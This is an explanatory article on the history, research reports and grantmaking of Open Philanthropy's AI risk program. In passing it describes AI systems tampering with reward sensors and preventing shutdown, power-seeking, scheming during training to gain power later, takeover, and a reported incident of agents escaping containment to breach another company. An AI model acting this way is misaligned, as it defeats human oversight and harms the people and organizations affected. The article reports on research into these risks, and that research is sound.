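# Open Philanthropy's Potential Risks from Advanced AI program: history, grants and influence

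## How Open Philanthropy came to fund work on AI risk

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organization, called its program on the dangers of artificial intelligence Potential Risks from Advanced AI. The program made its first grants in 2015. It funds technical research on making AI systems safe, work on how governments and companies should govern them, and training for people in both fields. It has become the largest philanthropic funder of such work. Open Philanthropy renamed the program Navigating Transformative AI in October 2025 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving a month later. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organization is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (funding people, training and institutions to help a research field grow).

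### Who pays and who decides

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2011, while setting up their foundation, Good Ventures, they asked GiveWell for advice. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had started GiveWell, a nonprofit, in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. That meeting led to GiveWell Labs, a joint effort to find good uses for very large sums in any cause, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in June 2017, and dropped the word "Project" from its name in 2019. Open Philanthropy and GiveWell now have separate staff, budgets and governing bodies, though each has a leader on the other's board (GiveWell 2017).

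Stanford PACS, Stanford University's center on philanthropy, noted in an interview with Tuna that Good Ventures has no staff of its own. Open Philanthropy's employees find, investigate and recommend grants. The money then goes out through several legal entities, including a public charity, a social welfare organization (a type of nonprofit that US law gives more room to lobby) and the Good Ventures Foundation. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists four members of the board that governs the main company, all with other ties to the organization or its funders. Tuna, who chairs the board, and Moskovitz are the principal donors, and Alexander Berger is the chief executive. The fourth member, Hassenfeld, runs GiveWell, which receives part of its operating budget from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures.

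Outside donors have become more important to the organization. They supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), and the organization has turned its programs, including AI, into funds that other donors can join. Berger (2026) put the total for 2025 at over $1 billion in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, so outside money made up roughly a fifth. That share is for all causes, including lead poisoning and farm animals, and not just AI.

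### From critic to funder

Karnofsky first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007, from people close to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its best-known thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would reshape the world to suit its own goals, which would be ruinous unless someone took great care in setting them. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

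Karnofsky gave his reasons at length two years later in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The Institute wanted to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals are in reasonable harmony with what humans want. He objected that any all-powerful machine built to such a theory would still be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 brilliant people had checked the argument for the machine's safety, reasoning that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

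Karnofsky's best-known objection concerned what he called tool AI. A tool calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given a data set, and displays the result, whereas an agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, shows the driver the best-scoring route, which the driver may ignore. Karnofsky wrote that nearly all existing software kept calculating an action separate from executing it, so programmers could leave out the execution. He argued that a very capable tool would have no motive to deceive anyone and could even help design a safe agent. Yudkowsky had already argued that a machine that only answers questions still needs goals to direct its own thinking, but Karnofsky found that argument too vague. Others told him that people would build agents anyway, to outrun their rivals. He answered that people that reckless were unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness.

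Karnofsky also thought the Institute's scenario was too specific. It assumed a sudden jump to a machine superior to humans in every way, whereas specialized systems might first change the world so much that earlier theories no longer applied. He doubted the organization itself because it had few impressive endorsements and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. He rejected supporters' frequent argument that the stakes were high enough to justify a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. He called this a form of "Pascal's Mugging", in which an enormous payoff makes up for a probability nobody can defend. He still considered reducing threats to human survival a fairly promising area for philanthropy and said he would look into it.

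Karnofsky changed his mind mostly because of how other experts behaved. In 2012 he had assumed that computer scientists ignored the Institute because they knew of strong counterarguments. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked in machine learning, he came to suspect that their colleagues had never considered the question, or feared looking unserious. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book whose message Karnofsky thought was very close to the Institute's. He expected AI researchers to pan it, but Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that the problem was real, and none of the critics Karnofsky read used anything like his tool argument. A conference in early 2015, held by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, settled the point for him. In Open Philanthropy's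 *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he concluded that no academic field held the relevant expertise.

That explains why experts were silent, but it only partly answers Karnofsky's 2012 objections. He gave up much of the tool argument because reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards, looked like an easier route to agents than to tools, and because deep learning produced systems whose workings were hard to inspect. Later events have supported that change of mind. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of the closed environment meant to hold them and breached another company, Hugging Face. Karnofsky kept more of his complaint about untested theories, and it shaped his preference for funding work by machine learning researchers on problems they could already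 study.

Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk cautiously in 2015. Its first published investigation of the subject, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described a tiny field in which MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each ran on about $1 million a year. Elon Musk had just given FLI $10 million for research grants, and Karnofsky wondered whether the cause had stopped being neglected just as it convinced him. But FLI's call for proposals drew about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total, nearly ten times Musk's donation. Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million in August 2015, according to the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. A panel of experts chose the recipients, and Open Philanthropy would not have taken part otherwise.

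### The argument of May 2016

In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority for the year. He was mainly committing senior staff time, which was scarcer than money, and he promised a formal review after about a year. He justified the priority using Open Philanthropy's three criteria for choosing causes: importance (how many are affected, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little others do) and tractability (how much a funder can achieve).

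Importance rested on a new term. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed version offered three ways to qualify, any one of them sufficient:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition;
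- AI that could perform, at about the cost of human labor, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of total wages as of 2016;
- an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

The term is deliberately broader than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". A system that only sped up science would count, even if it lacked common sense or consciousness.

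Karnofsky was moderately confident that the probability of transformative AI within 20 years was "at least 10%", and highly confident that a thorough inquiry would give a figure of at least 1%. Surveys of researchers supported this. In the one he trusted most, the median answer for when there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs was 2024, and the mean was 2034. But he suspected that respondents had answered without much thought, so he relied instead on long discussions with three young researchers: Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they listed the core problems that AI had yet to solve. The list was fairly short, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky wrote that a longer or more varied list would have lowered his estimate. He also admitted that the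 three were friends of his, all early in their careers, and not a representative sample. Most of the discussions were private, so readers had to take the 10% estimate largely on trust. The program later tried to explain its reasoning publicly in its timeline reports.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky then described how AI could cause harm through misuse or accidents. Authoritarians, terrorists or others seeking power could misuse technologies that AI had made possible. Accidents could happen if capable systems pursued goals that their designers had specified badly. He gave the example of a program that learns to play a video game by maximizing its score. A much more capable successor, acting in the real world, might find that it could score highest by tampering with the sensor that reports its reward and preventing anyone from shutting it down. Testing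 might not reveal this, because the system would need considerable skill and access before it could use the strategy. Karnofsky thought such a catastrophe unlikely overall, because people would take precautions, but likely enough to matter. He gave less weight to unemployment and inequality, which he expected to develop gradually and to attract other funders.

Karnofsky was fairly confident that the risks were neglected. The few organizations working on them had little contact with mainstream machine learning, and most had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find how to do the most good. Musk had moved his attention to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size with the same focus.

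Tractability was the weak point in the case for funding this work, and had long been Karnofsky's main reason for holding back. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and by then today's technical work could be useless. He changed his mind because the 20-year estimate made current methods more likely to matter, and because there was a growing list of research problems that people could start on at once. Even if the early research came to nothing, it would train people who understood the risks and would be there when the technology arrived. Fields grow slowly, which is also why he regarded 20 years as urgent.

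The case for funding work on AI risk relied on what Open Philanthropy calls hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail because a few large successes may justify the rest. Suppose $1 million can fund either a safe project with a 90% chance of producing 20 units of benefit or a risky one with a 10% chance of producing 500. The risky project has the higher expected benefit, at 50 units compared with 18.

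| Project | Chance of success | Benefit if it succeeds | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 20 | 18 |
| Risky | 10% | 500 | 50 |
| Risky, with worse odds | 1% | 500 | 5 |

The risky project has a 90% chance of failing but is still worth nearly three times as much as the safe one on average. A funder who backs ten such projects, each independent of the others, has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and a 35% chance of spending $10 million without any. If the chance of success were 1%, the safe project would be worth more; the two are equal at 3.6%. The method therefore needs carefully estimated probabilities, and Karnofsky insisted that his 10% was such an estimate and not a case of Pascal's Mugging. But the 10% was only the chance that the technology would arrive in time. The danger also had to be real and the grant had to reduce it, and he gave no figures for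 either.

Karnofsky openly acknowledged much of this in his list of reservations. He wrote that he and his colleagues might be in an "echo chamber" of close advisors and effective altruists. He also wrote that talk of AI catastrophe had already produced alarmist press coverage, and that more of it could lead to premature regulation, which he thought would be harmful at that stage. His other reservations were that AI companies might deal with the risks unprompted, that accidents might prove easy to prevent, and that planning for such a distant technology might be futile.

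To guard against an echo chamber, Open Philanthropy sought out AI researchers it did not already know well, especially skeptics. It asked for 35 conversations and got 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. Most of the researchers had given the subject little thought and seemed broadly supportive. Strong skeptics were rarer than Karnofsky had expected, but a few prominent researchers he thought likely to be highly skeptical declined to talk. The exercise showed that the field would not be generally hostile to the plan. It was a weak test of the argument, however, because most supporters had not studied the argument and some of its likeliest opponents did not take part.

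### The people in charge and the change of name

Karnofsky led the work at first, with Nick Beckstead, who had interviewed people in the field for the early investigation. Daniel Dewey, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed the field under contract in 2015 and became the program's first dedicated officer. Luke Muehlhauser took on AI governance. In 2012, as executive director of the Singularity Institute, he had read a draft of Karnofsky's critique of the institute and conceded that the complaints were either correct or had never been clearly answered in writing. Ajeya Cotra researched AI timelines at Open Philanthropy before moving to grantmaking, and later led the technical side.

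Open Philanthropy had two chief executives for a time. According to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main website, Karnofsky oversaw AI, biosecurity and other work on the long-term future, while Berger oversaw global health and development. Berger has led the organization alone since 2023, and Karnofsky left in April 2024. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Emily Oehlsen oversees the AI work under Berger, who joined to research global public health and was at first "a bit skeptical" of the interest in AI.

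Open Philanthropy renamed the program under Berger. Some people had taken the old name to mean that the organization opposed AI, or technology in general, and its *AI Program Update* (2025) was meant to correct that impression. Staff also wanted room to fund work on securing the largest benefits of AI, though they described their thinking on this as still at an early stage. They announced no change in priorities or in how they would judge grants, and most of the money would still go to preventing catastrophe. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that he expected AI to do more good than harm, so the new name was closer to a view the program had held from the start.

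Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly because outsiders treated the old name as another word for Good Ventures or confused the organization with better-known ones. The word "Open" had also come to fit less well. In 2014 it stood partly for unusual transparency, and staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. Coefficient Giving concedes in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that this practice "didn't scale well". On the new website each fund features a selection of its grants, whereas the old site had a single central database.

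## The research reports behind the program's view of AI

Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of when transformative AI might arrive relied heavily on private conversations. Open Philanthropy therefore hired its own researchers, an unusual step for a grantmaker, to examine the beliefs behind its largest funding decisions. Their team was called Worldview Investigations.

The team asked when transformative AI would arrive, how fast the change would be and how dangerous. The answers affect how a funder should spend. If the technology is fifty years away, a funder can pay for doctorates and wait for the graduates, but if it is ten years away, the money has to go to people who can already do the work. Governments could respond to harms as they appeared during a gradual transition, but in one lasting a year or two they would have to rely on existing plans. The size of the danger affects how much funding AI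 should receive compared with pandemics or malaria. Open Philanthropy never adopted the team's answers as official doctrine, and says it has no "institutional view" on AI because its staff and grantees often disagree.

### When: the biological anchors report

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when a company or government could afford enough computation to train a transformative model. She measured computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP.

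Cotra started with the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had used four methods in 2020 to estimate the brain's computing power. He counted the signals passing between neurons, scaled up from programs that copy the work of a small region such as the retina, calculated the most computation the brain's energy use could physically allow, and considered how much information neurons can send one another. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. Cotra used that as her central figure and multiplied it by ten, because she expected human designs to be cruder than nature's.

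That gives the cost of running a brain-sized model. To get the much larger cost of training one, Cotra used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs to process as much data as a person does in one second, about 10¹⁶ FLOP. P is its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network. Cotra put this at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. K·P^α is the number of training examples the model needs. With α near 0.8, a model ten times larger needs about six times as many examples. H, the "effective horizon length", is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be months or years for learning to master new skills. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, so she split her main hypothesis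 into three versions, with horizons of up to about 17 minutes, 12 days and 32 years.

Cotra added three anchors based more directly on biology. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and multiplies it by 1,000 because machines need far more training than children. The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. She assumed 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP per second), over 10¹⁶ seconds, for a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

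The table gives the typical requirement under each anchor using 2020 methods, and the probability Cotra assigned to that anchor. The medians for the genome and medium-horizon anchors come from a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
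| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | none given | 10% |

The anchors' medians span fourteen powers of ten, and each has a wide spread around it. Cotra trimmed the low end, reasoning that if a transformative model cost only a few million dollars to train, some company would already have trained one. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and had little effect on the more expensive anchors.

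The rest of the model estimates when someone could afford that much computation. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. At that price, the 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP of the medium-horizon anchor, for example, would have cost $300 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's annual output. By 2045, the price and the amount needed would each have halved ten times, cutting the cost about a millionfold to some $300 billion, or roughly 1% of the US economy today.

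Repeating this calculation across all the anchors gave about an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a post on his personal blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky wrote that he found Cotra's forecast the most informative.

Tom Davidson, another member of the team, tried the opposite approach in *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* (2021). He ignored AI's technical details and reasoned from how long other ambitious research efforts took, which gave about an 8% chance of AI with general human-level abilities by 2036.

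In 2022, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that her original threshold had been too high. She had imagined a model able to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest. Programming also suits short-horizon training, since a computer can check much of the work immediately. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten.

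She acknowledged the social pressures on such forecasts. Her friends mostly expected AI soon, and she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early. She also doubted that the revision would change spending much. In theory it meant more money for AI relative to biosecurity, but the program already wanted to spend more on AI than its staff had time to investigate.

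### The argument over the anchors

The best-known criticism came from MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) imagined a conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec had compared the brain's computing power with a graph of computer performance and predicted human-level AI for around 2010. His forecast of computer performance was off by only about two years. Yudkowsky argued that the date of human-level AI depends on available computation, on knowledge of algorithms, and on how much computation a given level of knowledge requires. A forecaster can read the first off a graph, but the third is almost unknown, so even a correct forecast of computation can give a completely wrong date. Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's Law", a half-joking rule that forecasters always put powerful AI thirty years away, as Cotra had.

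In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky argued that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for a prediction. Cotra had described one very expensive way to build transformative AI. By the time someone can afford it, people may well have built transformative AI that way or found a cheaper way. A new kind of AI would therefore bring the date forward, and the estimate would still hold as a soft upper limit. On Platt's Law, Karnofsky replied that his own median was forty years away and that he knew people who had read the same report and settled on fifteen years or less.

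Karnofsky was right about the logic, but Cotra had also written that her probabilities were best read as "a rough central estimate", so critics could fairly judge them on that basis. Yudkowsky made a riskier prediction when he suspected that a model built like GPT-3 would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level, however large it became. Later models built on the same foundations have far surpassed that level. He was closer on the date, since he expected powerful AI well before 2050.

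David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, reviewed an April 2020 draft in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. He mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach of mixing several anchors. The mixture turned out to matter less than it appears to. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander notes that the anchors requiring the least and most compute roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

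### How fast: explosive growth and takeoff

In his own report, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman fitted a mathematical model to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. Growth sped up over that period, as more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. When growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes 20 years and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into about 67 years (20 ÷ 0.3). Roodman's fitted model reached infinite output, which is impossible, around 2047. He took this as a sign that steady growth may not be the normal state of an economy, and did not expect output to become infinite.

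In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson found it plausible that economic growth could be ten times faster by 2100, although it has stayed near 2% a year in the richest countries since 1900. Davidson attributed the steady rate to richer families no longer having more children, which meant that extra output stopped producing extra researchers. AI that could replace workers in most jobs would restore that link, because a company can quickly turn income into more computers to do the work. Economists who reviewed the report raised doubts, and Open Philanthropy published the exchanges. A central worry about such models is bottlenecks. If AI does 95% of the work in developing a drug but the clinical trial still takes five years, the drug will still take at least five years. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on AI replacing people at nearly everything.

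Karnofsky drew on this work in his *Most Important Century* essays (2021), in which he argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in human history.

Davidson then combined the economics with Cotra's approach in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. In his model, investors pay for larger training runs, which produce AI that can do more tasks, including some of the work of designing chips and algorithms. This makes computation cheaper and training more efficient, so the next model can do still more of the research.

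The result depends mainly on four quantities: how much computation full automation requires, how much less is enough for the first 20%, how quickly investment grows, and how much progress each extra unit of research effort buys. The second is the distance to cover, and a small gap means a fast takeoff whatever else is true. If the last is low, because good ideas become harder to find, the feedback weakens. With a median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP under 2020 algorithms, Davidson gave these probabilities, and he also showed how they would change if the requirement were 100,000 times smaller:

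| Length of takeoff | Requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Requirement of 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 70% | 90% |

AI that arrives earlier than expected is also likely to improve faster once it arrives, leaving less time to prepare both before and after it arrives. Davidson expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take less than a year unless people chose to slow down. This is an argument for funding safety research and emergency plans before the danger is obvious.

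### How dangerous: Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the team's most careful attempt to quantify the danger. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would help those plans. Such a system may seek power in pursuit of almost any goal, because money, computers and freedom from being shut down help with most goals.

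Carlsmith divided the argument that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
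| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5% |

The product is 5.1%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, objected that this kind of multiplication makes the estimate too low. He argued that few people will assign 98% to a claim about the future, and six cautious estimates of 80% multiply to only 26%. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the later ones. If companies have built systems that are hard to control and deployed them anyway, the world is already handling danger badly, so the later premises should be more likely. A list of steps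 can also leave out other routes to the same disaster. Soares's own figures for the six premises gave more than 77%. David Thorstad, a philosopher who also reviewed the report, arrived at less than 0.001%.

Carlsmith acknowledged the problem, and the exercise still has uses. Two readers can use the table to see which premises they disagree on, which they couldn't do with a single number. The estimate is also easy to update. Someone who now regards the first two premises as settled, and keeps Carlsmith's other figures, gets about 10%. Most of the remaining doubt then comes from the third and fifth premises, on how hard alignment is and whether people could contain a failure.

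The same staff also wrote about how such failures might happen and what researchers could do about them. In *Without Specific Countermeasures* (2022), Cotra argued that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced to train the most powerful systems they could by the most straightforward method. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examined whether a model might behave well during training in order to gain power later, which he called a "disturbingly plausible outcome". Cotra had earlier proposed an experiment called sandwiching, in which people who know less than a model about a subject try to make it reliable, and experts who know more then check whether they succeeded.

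### Paying for disagreement

Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest offered $225,000 for essays on two questions: how likely AI with general human-level abilities was to arrive by 2043, and how likely a catastrophe from losing control of it would be if it arrived by 2070. The money was divided into six prizes, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000.

The economists Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one first prize for inferring from low long-term interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. People who expect to be much richer or dead soon have less reason to save, so a widespread belief that such AI is imminent should raise those rates. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to suddenly outpace its alignment. The second prizes went to David Wheaton, who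 put the chance of AI deceiving its trainers by default below 1%, and Zach Freitas-Groff, who used historical comparisons to estimate the risk from AI. The third prizes went to Michael Cohen, who argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Alex Bates, who replaced single probabilities of the kind Carlsmith used with ranges. Bates found that most of the resulting scenarios carried low risk, while a few carried high risk.

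Most of the winning essays, then, argued for less worry than the program's staff had. This suggests that the judges were fair to opposing views, but there is little sign that the essays changed anyone's mind. In announcing the results, Open Philanthropy said that the judges did not endorse every argument and disagreed with some conclusions, and it reported no change in its own estimates. Staff later shifted their views toward earlier dates because of progress in AI.

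### The forecasts in late 2026

Cotra underestimated the speed of progress, mostly because she expected better algorithms to increase what each unit of computation could achieve by only about 30% a year. The actual figure has been nearer 200%, according to Astral Codex Ten. She had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI because she suspected that researchers improve fastest on narrow, well-defined tests. She had warned readers that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

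The computation effectively available for training, including gains from hardware and spending, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson had expected. Over ten years, that gap compounds to a more than 50,000-fold difference. Davidson's model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, had put the median for human-level AI at 2043. When the analyst John Crox replaced its assumptions with measured growth rates, the median moved to 2030. The model's structure therefore looks sound. But Cotra had entered algorithmic progress as a single rate rather than a range, so her results looked more certain than her caveats implied.

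Cotra's median date has not been refuted, because her definition of transformative AI required something like a tenfold rise in world economic growth, which has not happened. But progress toward it has been much faster than most of the program's staff expected. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models could succeed half the time on software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. Some forecasters already expected powerful AI soon and have hardly changed their dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in its update for the second quarter of 2026 that its dates had become only slightly earlier.

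In March 2026 Berger wrote that he was struck by "how much more accurate" people with short timelines had been than he was. He had half expected progress to slow each year, but it had not. He added that extending recent trends is also how financial bubbles form. Coefficient Giving still plans for a range of dates and considers most of its AI work worth doing even if transformative AI is far off. But Claire Zabel, a longtime staff member, now leads a team working out what to do if it arrives within a few years. Shorter timelines are also one reason for the growth in giving in 2026.

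Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith, who wrote the main reports, all left in 2025. Davidson went to Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, Cotra to METR and Carlsmith to Anthropic. Berger took it as a good sign that other organizations could now support such work, some of them with Coefficient Giving's money. He also said that Coefficient Giving increasingly needed its own researchers to turn outside work into plans for grants. Even with a good theoretical paper on using AI to do safety research, he said, someone at Coefficient Giving would still have to work out what to fund.

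## What the grants paid for and how they were chosen

Grant investigators at Coefficient Giving, usually staff members who specialize in the field, work out what to fund. They find most grantees themselves and then have to persuade senior colleagues.

### From first conversation to payment

According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator first talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. If that colleague agrees the idea is worth pursuing, the investigator spends one to three months on it, or four to six for a complicated grant. The grantee typically spends about 20 hours on the process. The investigator then sends a fuller case to senior leaders, who usually decide within a week or two.

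The remaining steps are mostly legal, and the organization paying the grant makes its own checks. Over 99.5% of the grants that leaders approve are paid. Most grantees don't have to write formal reports, though the investigator often asks for an update about every six months.

Investigators have always had a lot of freedom. Helen Toner, who managed the process in its early years, argued in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that requiring many people to agree would rule out some of the best ideas, because a specialist may have good grounds for a grant that would take colleagues months to understand. Under a rule adopted by 2017, senior staff had to understand and support at least half of each program officer's grantmaking. Up to 40% could go to grants that senior staff could imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10% could go to grants that met neither test, after basic checks that they would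 not endanger the organization.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened the process. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Staff approved $10 million for the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking to him. He is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Under the old timetable, the investigation alone would usually have taken at least a month.

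Fewer approvals mean fewer people who might catch a mistake, and investigators often know the people they fund. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires investigators to keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and investments that could affect their judgment. In serious cases the investigator has to withdraw. Outsiders can't easily check how well this works. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped disclosing personal ties in its public write-ups in August 2017 and removed most of the older disclosures. Staff argued that ruling out every grant with a personal connection would mean missing some of their best opportunities.

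Outsiders also see less of the reasoning than they once did. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had stopped explaining every grant in detail. Staff wrote several thousand words about a 2016 grant of $500,000 to MIRI, but their page on a 2022 grant of $10.7 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, gave little beyond the amount, the duration and a sentence on what Redwood does. Open Philanthropy published a page with a brief summary for most grants until mid-2025. Coefficient Giving now promises only a database entry for the vast majority, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* gives reasons for keeping a few grants secret, including the risk that a grantee's political opponents would use the information.

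### MIRI and Stuart Russell's center

MIRI was unusually hard to assess because it worked outside academia, on mathematics that few people were qualified to judge. In 2016 Open Philanthropy arranged a review of five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check, such as the claim that the trillionth digit of pi is a 7. The fifth concerned how a computer system could reason reliably about programs like itself.

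Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano) read each of the four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside reviews. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research was supposed to make AI safer, and the staff and advisors then met for a full day.

Apart from one paper that its outside reviewer admired, the advisors mostly found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisors strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, the prospect that had made the program urgent. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it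 had made real progress, because they had too little time to discuss the ideas.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". It decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave something partly because its assessment of the research might be wrong. Christiano, who had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisors, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. The advisors also thought MIRI deserved some support for having written in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001. Part of the grant compensated MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy's staff could see a case for any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one they thought would most accurately signal their attitude.

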